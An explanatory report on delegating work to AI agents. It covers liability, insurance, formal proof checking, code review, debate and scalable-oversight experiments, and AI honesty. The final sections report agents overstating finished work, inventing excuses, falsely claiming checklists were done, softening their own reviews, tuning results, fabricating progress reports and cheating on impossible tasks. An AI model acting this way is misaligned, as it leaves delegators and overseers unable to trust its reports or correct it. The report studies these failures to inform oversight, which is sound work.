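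Delegates may hire other agents. Suppose the payment agent gives the currency work to a second agent, which gives the exchange rates to a third. The company has an agreement only with the payment agent's operator, so each agent checks the work of the one it hired and signs a statement about it. Claims for damages pass back along the chain in the same way. Because no user can audit a long chain, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for fresh authority.

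They also warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", where a person without real control is there to take the blame. An engineer given an hour to approve 20,000 lines of code would be in that position.

### How far anyone has tested the scheme

*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a proposal and reports no experiments. *AESP* (2026) calls it a conceptual treatment and matches the proposal's parts to the features of a payment system for agents. In *DelegateEval*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of verifiable tasks to whole platforms where people offer services through AI agents. They have not yet built the full set of test tasks or tried it on any model.

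Existing standards support only parts of the scheme. Tomašev and colleagues point out that A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, treats a task as complete once it is marked complete, without further verification. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, can cap what an agent spends, but it has no escrow, no milestone payments and no built-in way to get money back.

Researchers have tested the narrower idea of inspecting only some of the work and paying according to what the inspection finds. One experiment in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) used existing data on AI answers to general questions. The delegator could see each answer's length for free and could pay for a human to compare the answer with one from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Under the best contract, the delegator inspected only the short answers and paid for those that beat GPT-4's. This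 contract left the delegator significantly better off than other types did. But judging a short answer is far easier than judging two months of connected work.

### The payment software under contract

The head of engineering could divide the two months into five milestones: moving the customer records, charging in the old currencies, handling refunds, adding the three new currencies, and producing reports for the accounts department. She would release part of the budget after each one. The old program supplies the right answers for the old currencies but not for the new ones, so the accounts department would work out a few hundred examples by hand, including customers who move to another country between a payment and a refund.

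An independent reviewer would write further tests that the agent never sees. The reviewer could be an outside engineer or an agent built on another company's model. To be able to reverse the change, she would keep the old program running, move 1% of customers to the new one first, and store backups where the agent's credentials do not work.

These steps would catch many problems. The agent could not loosen the acceptance tests, because it would have no access to them. If last year's payments included customers covered by the odd rule for one country, the comparison would show that the rule was missing. The company would find the single-currency mistake at the third or fourth milestone instead of after the switch, but only if someone had thought of customers who move. The company would still need people who understand payments well enough to write the examples.

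### Where the comparison with contractors breaks down

A contractor who does bad work may lose savings, reputation or a licence. An AI agent has none of these, so any deposit against bad work comes from its operator. A deposit can still help, because it gives the operator a reason to test the agent. But the risk of losing the deposit falls on the operator, who may understand the agent's decisions no better than the client does.

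AI agents can also be copied, which contractors cannot. One assessment can cover 50 copies of an agent with the same set-up, whereas a company that hires 50 contractors has to assess each of them. But copies tend to share their faults, which contractors seldom do. Tomašev and colleagues call heavy reliance on a few models "cognitive monoculture" and warn that it could make many systems fail together. Spinellis adds that agents work so fast that a small misunderstanding can become thousands of consistent errors before anyone looks.

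People usually change slowly, so a contractor's last ten jobs are a fair guide to the next. An AI agent's record, however, may describe a model that its maker replaced last week. People could attach each record to a dated version, but the agent would then have almost no record after every update, and customers cannot always tell when a model has been updated. Records can also be manipulated, since an agent can build a good one by accepting only easy jobs, and one operator can run many agents under different names.

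Spinellis mentions that conscientious employees give companies a less obvious safeguard, because they may hesitate, object or notice that a formally correct instruction is absurd. Spinellis thinks an AI agent often will not. An agent that acts on its own initiative may not be a safeguard either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

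### Who is liable

The usual reply to the point about assets is that the agent's maker, or the company that deploys it, can pay instead. The law similarly makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, under a rule called vicarious liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a human agent also owes the client duties of loyalty and care, which courts can enforce against him. An AI agent "can owe nothing", so those duties have to move to someone else, such as the deployer.

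Courts have held companies responsible for what their AI systems tell people. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after booking. The airline refused to give him the discount, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. It rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves, as Schneier recounts in *AI and Liability* (2026).

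The law is less clear when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc reports that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent, and that it is uncertain whether the agent's maker or the business using it would be to blame. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody might be liable under current law.

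Systems that change themselves make this worse. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that, under current law, a maker's liability depends on what it could foresee and a user's on what she could control. If a system learns to do something that its maker could not foresee and its user could not control, both have a defence. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap". In the payment example, the agent might pick up a wrong rounding rule from its notes on an earlier job, even though the maker never wrote that rule and the head of engineering never saw it.

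Several American proposals would close part of the gap. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in 2025, would let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask a court to drop the case against them if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would treat the most advanced models as products even though they can learn or adapt. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators liable for hacking by agents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

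How careful a company must be to escape liability matters as much as which company is sued. Under negligence law, a maker that took reasonable care does not pay, even if its agent does harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether that rule is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay even if they had been careful. By contrast, OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure 100 people, if the developers had not acted recklessly and had published safety reports (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

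Another reply is that agents leave better evidence than people do. An agent's log can hold every instruction, command and file change, while a contractor forgets conversations and keeps few notes. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that such logs can show what a user authorised and relied on, and where the agent departed from its task, and that courts could then apply much of the existing law. Logs could make it easier to assign blame for the rounding rule once a customer complains.

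### Whether insurers will pay

Insurance lets a small company take on work whose failure would ruin it, and insurers often demand precautions that clients would not think of. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they did not mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, says this "silent AI" cover is ending. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced an optional clause, CG 40 47, for general liability insurance. It excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include systems that write code.

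Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing to use AI exclusions, but that it might not be clear how widely they were used until policies came up for renewal. The law firm Jones Day (2026) lists other policies that may still pay for some AI losses: cyber insurance, directors' insurance and cover for errors by technology companies.

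Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI. But they usually write these policies for security breaches, and an agent can cause a loss using access that the company gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives an example in which a company asks an agent to fix security holes, and the agent exploits one and exposes private data. There is no outside attacker and perhaps no unauthorised access. If an agent works as designed and makes a costly decision, some insurers may not count that as a cyber event. A few firms, including Armilla and Munich Re, sell cover for AI that performs badly or produces false information.

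Insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and faults shared by many companies make the problem harder. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI agent's error. If the errors are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in an average year and hardly ever more than $25 million. If all the companies use the same model and a fault in it affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive paying $1 billion in one year. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for such events, which would leave companies uninsured when the same fault affects many of them at once.

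### Keeping the skill to supervise

All these arrangements need people who can write a specification, set an acceptance test and recognise a bad answer. Boeing gave too much of that knowledge away when it had suppliers around the world build large sections of its 787 airliner, and the programme ran nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget. Spinellis thinks the outsourcing weakened Boeing's ability to see and fix problems at their source. He advises companies to keep enough expertise to judge a supplier's work and to replace the supplier if necessary.

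People can lose this expertise when they delegate work to AI. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "paradox of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Machines take over the routine work and leave people the rare, difficult cases, but people learn to handle difficult cases by doing routine ones. Beginners lose the most, because the small tasks they would have learned from are the easiest to give to an agent. At the payment company, the engineers who can judge refund code today learned to do so by fixing hundreds of minor refund bugs.

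The proposed remedy is to make delegation slightly inefficient on purpose. The system would sometimes give people tasks that an agent could do, and would give junior staff tasks just beyond their current ability. Agents could supply a partial solution at first and less help as the person improved. Experts who review an agent's work would have to write down their reasons, or list ways the work might fail, so that they keep thinking about it.

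Nobody has shown how much practice would be enough. Fixing one refund bug a month may keep an engineer familiar with refunds without preparing her to judge 200,000 lines that an agent wrote in a style of its own. Practice also costs money every month but helps only when an agent fails. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to push agents to skip expensive safety checks unless rules require them. Companies would face similar pressure to cut the time their staff spend practising.

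## Is AI work easier to check than to do?

All four views depend on how well people can judge what an AI system delivers. Leike expects judging to be much easier than doing the work, while Wentworth doubts this for anyone who does not know the field. People who want AI systems to earn trust, or who want to manage them as contractors, also need some results they can judge, because otherwise no system can build a meaningful record.

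A quick check can be useless. A reviewer can approve 20,000 lines of code in ten seconds, but the company learns nothing from her approval. Whether checking is easier than doing the work also depends on who would do the work. A check that takes a person a day is short compared with a year of human work, but long compared with an hour of an agent's work.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics is the most favourable case for checking AI work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman notes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that, according to OpenAI, each result took three hours on average. A human referee can easily spend longer than that on one paper, so the model may now find a proof in less time than a person needs to check it.

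OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) from the Chinese finance site 金融界.

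None of the three withdrawn papers came with code for Lean, the proof checker, but about 45% of the 722 did. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains the value of such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). To use Lean, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a programming language, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Even if the AI that wrote the proof is careless or dishonest, the kernel will reject an argument with a wrong sign in it.

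The kernel can also have faults, and in 2026 Lean's developers dealt with a bug that could have let a false proof through. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) points out that people can guard against this by exporting a proof and checking it independently, so that a false theorem would have to get past more than one checker.

Running the check can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check it, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. Even with these steps, running the check is far less work than reading the proof.

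### Checking that it is the right theorem

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but someone still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is 3 or more. Someone could easily write this in Lean as a claim about all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That claim is false, because 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>.

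People would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose someone added the condition that *a* is greater than *c*. Then *a<sup>n</sup>* alone is greater than *c<sup>n</sup>*, so the statement is trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof. Training a model by rewarding accepted proofs would favour slips that make theorems easier.

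Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. A person has to check only the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions that give the theorem its meaning, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

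The formal theorem may also cover less than the paper does. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also matches it in the finer sense that calculus requires. One counterexample would be enough to disprove it, and a separate build report says that Lean accepted the proof of one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers also argue that there are infinitely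 many counterexamples.

Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this basically an appeal to authority, because he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof himself. That kind of understanding may not matter to someone who delegates work. The payment company needs correct refunds more than it needs to understand why they are correct. Understanding matters more when people want to build on the work or judge whether it was worth doing.

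Formal checking is also getting easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own results. But people do not always use formal checking when they can. When OpenAI announced ten solved problems in August 2026, every solution came with a Lean proof, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Two months later, fewer than half of the manuscripts had any Lean code. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before it had finished some of the formal versions.

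In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists (2026) support formalizing mathematics on a large scale but worry about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. For instance, a wrong definition in a shared library would affect every later theorem that relies on it.

### Code that passes its tests

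No theorem captures everything users want from most software, so programmers rely on tests and on reading each other's code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, compared the two methods in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with automated tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

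The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. Reviewers evidently disagree a good deal about whether work is good enough to use. METR allowed for this by dividing each AI model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its solutions approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests were not good enough to accept.

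Some of the rejected code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other rejected code broke something else in the program or failed to fix the problem. A company that never meant to change the code again would care only about these more serious faults. But the payment company will have to maintain its new program for years, so it would care about the untidy code too.

The models tested were released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the agents had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* also explains that scores on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. One half is therefore a poor estimate of today's failure rate. The study's more lasting finding is that a set of tests programmers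 use to measure progress missed faults that a maintainer could see.

### What a revert rate misses

A simpler measure of quality is how often a company has to undo a change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of changes per developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after submitting an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

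This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) similarly found no broad decline in code quality in open-source projects that adopted AI. But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can reverse it. The revert rate is roughly the share of changes that are faulty multiplied by the share of faults that people notice and reverse. It can stay the same while the first rises and the second falls, as in this invented example:

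| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 40 (4%) | 160 (8%) |
| Faults that people notice and reverse | 20 (half) | 40 (a quarter) |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% |
| Faults still in the program | 20 | 120 |

He and colleagues do not know whether anything like this happened. They point out that reverts do not capture undiscovered defects, failures in service, or code that will be hard to maintain. Programmers may also correct a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. Some faults, like the single-currency database in the payment example, are too deeply built in to reverse.

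### When people cannot review fast enough

Review time limits how much a company can gain from delegation. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two to review. If an agent does the writing and this takes no staff time, the same staff can handle at most four times as many changes. If AI-written changes take three hours to review, the limit drops to about 2.7 times.

Several studies show a gap between code written and software finished. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180% but completed only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. App stores received more releases, but downloads did not rise to match. The need to review code cannot fully explain these results, since people also have to decide what to build, and customers have to want it.

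In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined review directly at 718 firms. They found that coding agents raised the number of proposed changes by 23%, but the number of tasks the firms finished did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

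Review seems to have weakened because of the amount of work, not because reviewers were more careless with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Comments may partly have fallen because there were fewer faults, or because an AI reviewer had already pointed them out. But people still reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use,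 so a company that tracked only whether a review had taken place would have seen little wrong.

Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which developers learning a new programming library understood it less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, if they used AI. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. At the payment company, an auditor might ask when the program charges a card a second time. If nobody on the team could answer, the company would have to postpone the release until someone could.

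### Judges who listen to arguments

Much delegated work cannot be checked with a proof or a test. To study how people might judge such work, researchers have to use questions whose answers they know and judges who do not know them. In the best-known early experiments on debate, the questions were about a story that the judge could not read but the debaters could quote. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who followed a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

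A judge who cannot read the story benefits from any honest quotation, so these gains may be a poor guide to cases where she has all the evidence but cannot make sense of it. Kenton and colleagues also tested such cases in 2024 and found that debate did not consistently beat letting an AI judge answer alone.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The head of engineering is in the judge's position when she asks the agent about its own work. In many of the experiments, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate, and that human judges made many of their errors because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

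*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger trial with people. Its five experiments had 507 participants and covered little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. They also ran similar tests with AI judges.

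| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but consultancy did not. Even after a debate, individual judges were wrong about two times in five, compared with half the time if they had guessed. The improvement on related questions and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could both be due to chance. In groups of similar people, minorities who started out right gave up their answers more often than minorities who started out wrong corrected theirs, while the reverse was true in diverse groups.

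Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had an AI system solve programming problems or visual puzzles, a second copy of the system criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge whether it was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic reduced the judge's false-approval rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

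In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Most of the benefit came from the first criticism, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The evidence covers only five pairings and tasks with definite answers. A company could still run the same test before relying on an AI reviewer, by giving it old work with known faults and comparing its results with those of the current staff reviewers.

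Two AI systems may help a judge more by cooperating than by debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weaker AI judges did better in 10 of 12 comparisons when two AI advisers worked together to resolve their disagreement than when the advisers debated.

Repeating a check helps only against some errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes between errors where the check passes a false claim even when done correctly and errors where the person does the check wrongly. If these happen at most 10% and 5% of the time, a false claim passes one round at most 15% of the time and three independent rounds at most about 0.3% of the time. But the rounds are not independent if the person misunderstands the subject.

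### Models that learn to get past their judges

In most of these experiments, the AI systems had not been trained against the people judging them, but a company does something close to that when it trains an agent on human approval. Wen and colleagues tested the effect of such training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train models to give answers people approve of. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about a long text, or solutions to programming problems.

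The training did not make the models better at either task, but it made them more convincing. People's false-approval rate rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems. In the invented example of the 100 deliverables, raising that rate from 20% to 44% would reduce the share of approved work that is sound from 66% to 47%. The models had no instructions to deceive anyone, so the result supports the claim that approval can diverge from quality even when the delegate is not dishonest.

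The judges had little time, and the models and training methods have changed since 2024. Later experiments have mostly used AI judges. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Debate may therefore slow the process that Wen and colleagues observed, but these studies do not show how well it would protect human judges.

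### As the gap in ability grows

A method that works on today's models could fail on better ones. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use to rank players. In chess, a player with a lead of 400 points should score about ten points in every eleven games. The researchers considered chains in which a trusted AI system oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next, much as in Clymer's scheme. They estimated the chance that oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in four games:

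| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game with secret killers | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. They come from curves the researchers fitted to AI models playing simplified games, so the exact figures mean little outside those games. In the code game, one side was trying to hide something, which is harder for a reviewer to catch than an honest mistake. But the low figure fits Leike's own warning that work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge.

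Better models can help the judge too. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models produced work that was harder to criticise but were also better critics. Whether people can check the work may depend on whether they can get reliable criticism from a model about as capable as the one that did it.

### Which view fits which work

Checking comes closest to replacing trust when a program can test the whole requirement and a person can read that requirement. This is true of formal proofs with short definitions and of some requirements for the payment software, such as the rule that no refund may exceed the original payment. Leike is largely right about this kind of work, and it hardly matters how opaque the agent is or how often it changes.

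The contractor view fits most business software better. Tests miss faults and reviewers disagree, but a company can release a change to a few customers, see what happens and reverse it. This works less well for faults that customers don't notice, and it requires the company to give reviewers enough time even when it is under pressure to produce more.

Wentworth's warning applies most when faults in the work appear late or never and the judges have little time or knowledge, as the people in the experiment by Wen and colleagues did. Debate and criticism can help such judges, but so far not enough for people to rely safely on their approval alone when a mistake would be disastrous. If people delegate this work anyway, they need evidence about the system that does it, as Greenblatt and Clymer propose.

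For software, a company could settle much of the disagreement by randomly assigning AI-written changes to either light or thorough human review. Outside engineers would then spend a day examining each change in a random sample of those approved, and the company would keep recording faults for a year. It would then compare the two groups by the share of approved changes that had a serious fault, including any later reversed. If light review let through hardly any more serious faults than thorough review, the fall in human comments would not be a concern.

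For work that needs judgement, researchers could repeat the experiment by Wen and colleagues with current models and add a critic. They would train one group of models on the approval of people who see only the answer, and another on the approval of people who also see a strong critic's objections. After each round of training, new judges would assess each group's answers under the same conditions used in its training. If Wentworth is right, the false-approval rate should climb in both groups, whereas if Leike is right, a good critic should keep it roughly level in the second.

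Researchers would need only about 290 judgements of unsound answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-approval rates of 20% and 30%. Finding suitable questions is harder, because nobody can measure a false-approval rate on questions where even experts do not know the answer. Researchers could partly approximate such questions by using judges who know less and less about the subject, and seeing how quickly the critic's help stops being enough.

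## Do AI systems report their work honestly, and can inspection tell?

Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI agents often make their work sound better than it is, which would bring delegation closer to the scam that Wentworth described. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes Greenblatt's experience with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

He found that the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They did this mostly on large, difficult tasks that were unlike ordinary software engineering and that a program could not easily check. He often left agents running unattended on jobs at the limit of their ability, so his experience is not typical. He expects people who work closely with a model on everyday programming to see less of this.

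### Work that looks finished

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that it could be interrupted at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually done the rewrite, it said it had not.

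In another case, an AI ran a script to set up some new computers. The script failed with error messages, but the AI told him the job was done. He also had several AIs compete to improve a score, then asked another AI to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was blatant cheating, which the merging AI did not point out. It said so at once when he asked, but by then he had wasted time on the merged version.

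The models tended to skip the harder parts of a job, especially where nobody would notice right away. In the payment software, an agent that did this would be more likely to neglect refunds for customers who have moved abroad than the card payment it shows in the demonstration.

Greenblatt tried several remedies. He told the models to be thorough, gave them a checklist to complete before stopping, and required them to have a second AI review their work. They made up excuses, such as time limits that did not exist. He then set up the software so that a model could stop only after writing that it had completed the checklist, but models sometimes wrote this when it was false. His final setup, which included a separate AI that divided the work and assigned whatever was missing, mostly solved the problem but made the work slower and the results more bloated.

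AI reviewers caught many faults, but write-ups of the work sometimes misled them, occasionally even when their instructions specified exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Their ratings could also be a poor guide to real progress, because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. When the working agent wrote the reviewer's instructions, it sometimes asked for a much gentler review. The head of engineering should therefore write those instructions herself and give the reviewer the code before the agent's description of it.

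Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, had similar trouble when he used Claude to write a paper. A reader quotes his account in the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of finding the errors. When Schwartz asked for a band showing the uncertainty in a result, Claude dropped one source of uncertainty because it made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. It had found no more mistakes when he asked it to double-check. He concluded he would have to check every step himself.

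### Dishonesty or incompetence

Greenblatt has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. He suspects that training rewarded them for appearing to succeed on tasks that were hard to grade, and that they picked up habits that make their work look good. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking". He would consider a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest, though he says the comparison has limits.

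An employee of an AI company replied in the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that the problem was real but less frightening than the kinds of misalignment many people had expected by now. The employee said that current models don't pursue hidden long-term goals or plot against their overseers, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked, so their bad habits are easier to detect and measure than a strategy would be. Another reader thought Greenblatt had been too generous, because a system doing its best to get whatever training had rewarded would also do everything he described.

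Other readers saw this as an ordinary workplace problem. People in large organisations also hide mistakes and overstate their abilities, because those who do it successfully are more likely to be promoted. One reader added that correcting an AI model might be cheaper than correcting a whole workforce.

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, thought incompetence might be a greater danger than overselling, because people notice overselling even on easy tasks, which gives companies a reason to fix it. Once that was fixed, a model might still try its best to solve a difficult safety problem and produce a wrong answer that convinced both its users and itself. Current models show signs of such sincere error. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, overestimates the originality of small variations on existing work.

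Greenblatt's models quickly admitted gaps when asked, which is the best evidence that they were not simply incompetent, since a model that could not recognise a gap could not have reported it. But this does not prove that a model knew about the gap earlier, because the question gives it a reason to look again. A model may also take the question as a hint that something is wrong. Greenblatt once asked an AI to look for issues, and it kept asking which issue he meant, although he had no particular one in mind.

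Even so, asking an agent about its work takes little effort and can show a delegator where to look. Suppose an agent delivers 100 pieces of work, of which 20 are incomplete. When asked about each one, it admits to gaps in 18 of the 20 incomplete pieces, but also reports gaps in 24 of the 80 complete ones. Of the 42 pieces it flags, 18 (43%) are incomplete, compared with two of the other 58. If the delegator has time to review only 42 pieces, she can choose the ones it flagged. This would stop working if the agent's maker penalised admissions during training.

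Some models have gone beyond staying silent and given false accounts of their work. According to one reader, Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7 describes a version of Mythos Preview that had never started part of a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model made up technical details and said that checking would delay the work. Anthropic said that attempts to conceal mistakes were very rare in early versions of Mythos Preview, and that it had seen no clear cases in the final version.

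### Whether newer models are more honest

AI companies publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and some features were never built. Digital Applied (2026) reports the results from Anthropic's card. Other tests set impossible tasks, which a model can appear to complete only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Mythos Preview, reports how often the model cheated with and without an instruction not to.

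| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest summary of a failed coding session | 65.2% (Sonnet 4.6) | 4.6% (Fable 5), 3.7% (Opus 4.8), 6.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Cheating on impossible coding problems | 45.0% (Opus 4.6) | 37.5% (Mythos Preview) |
| The same, when told not to cheat | 37.5% (Opus 4.6) | 20.0% (Mythos Preview) |
| Cheating on impossible tasks in a graphical interface | 24.0% (Opus 4.6) | 13.3% (Mythos Preview) |
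| The same, when told not to cheat | 31.6% (Opus 4.6) | 3.8% (Mythos Preview) |

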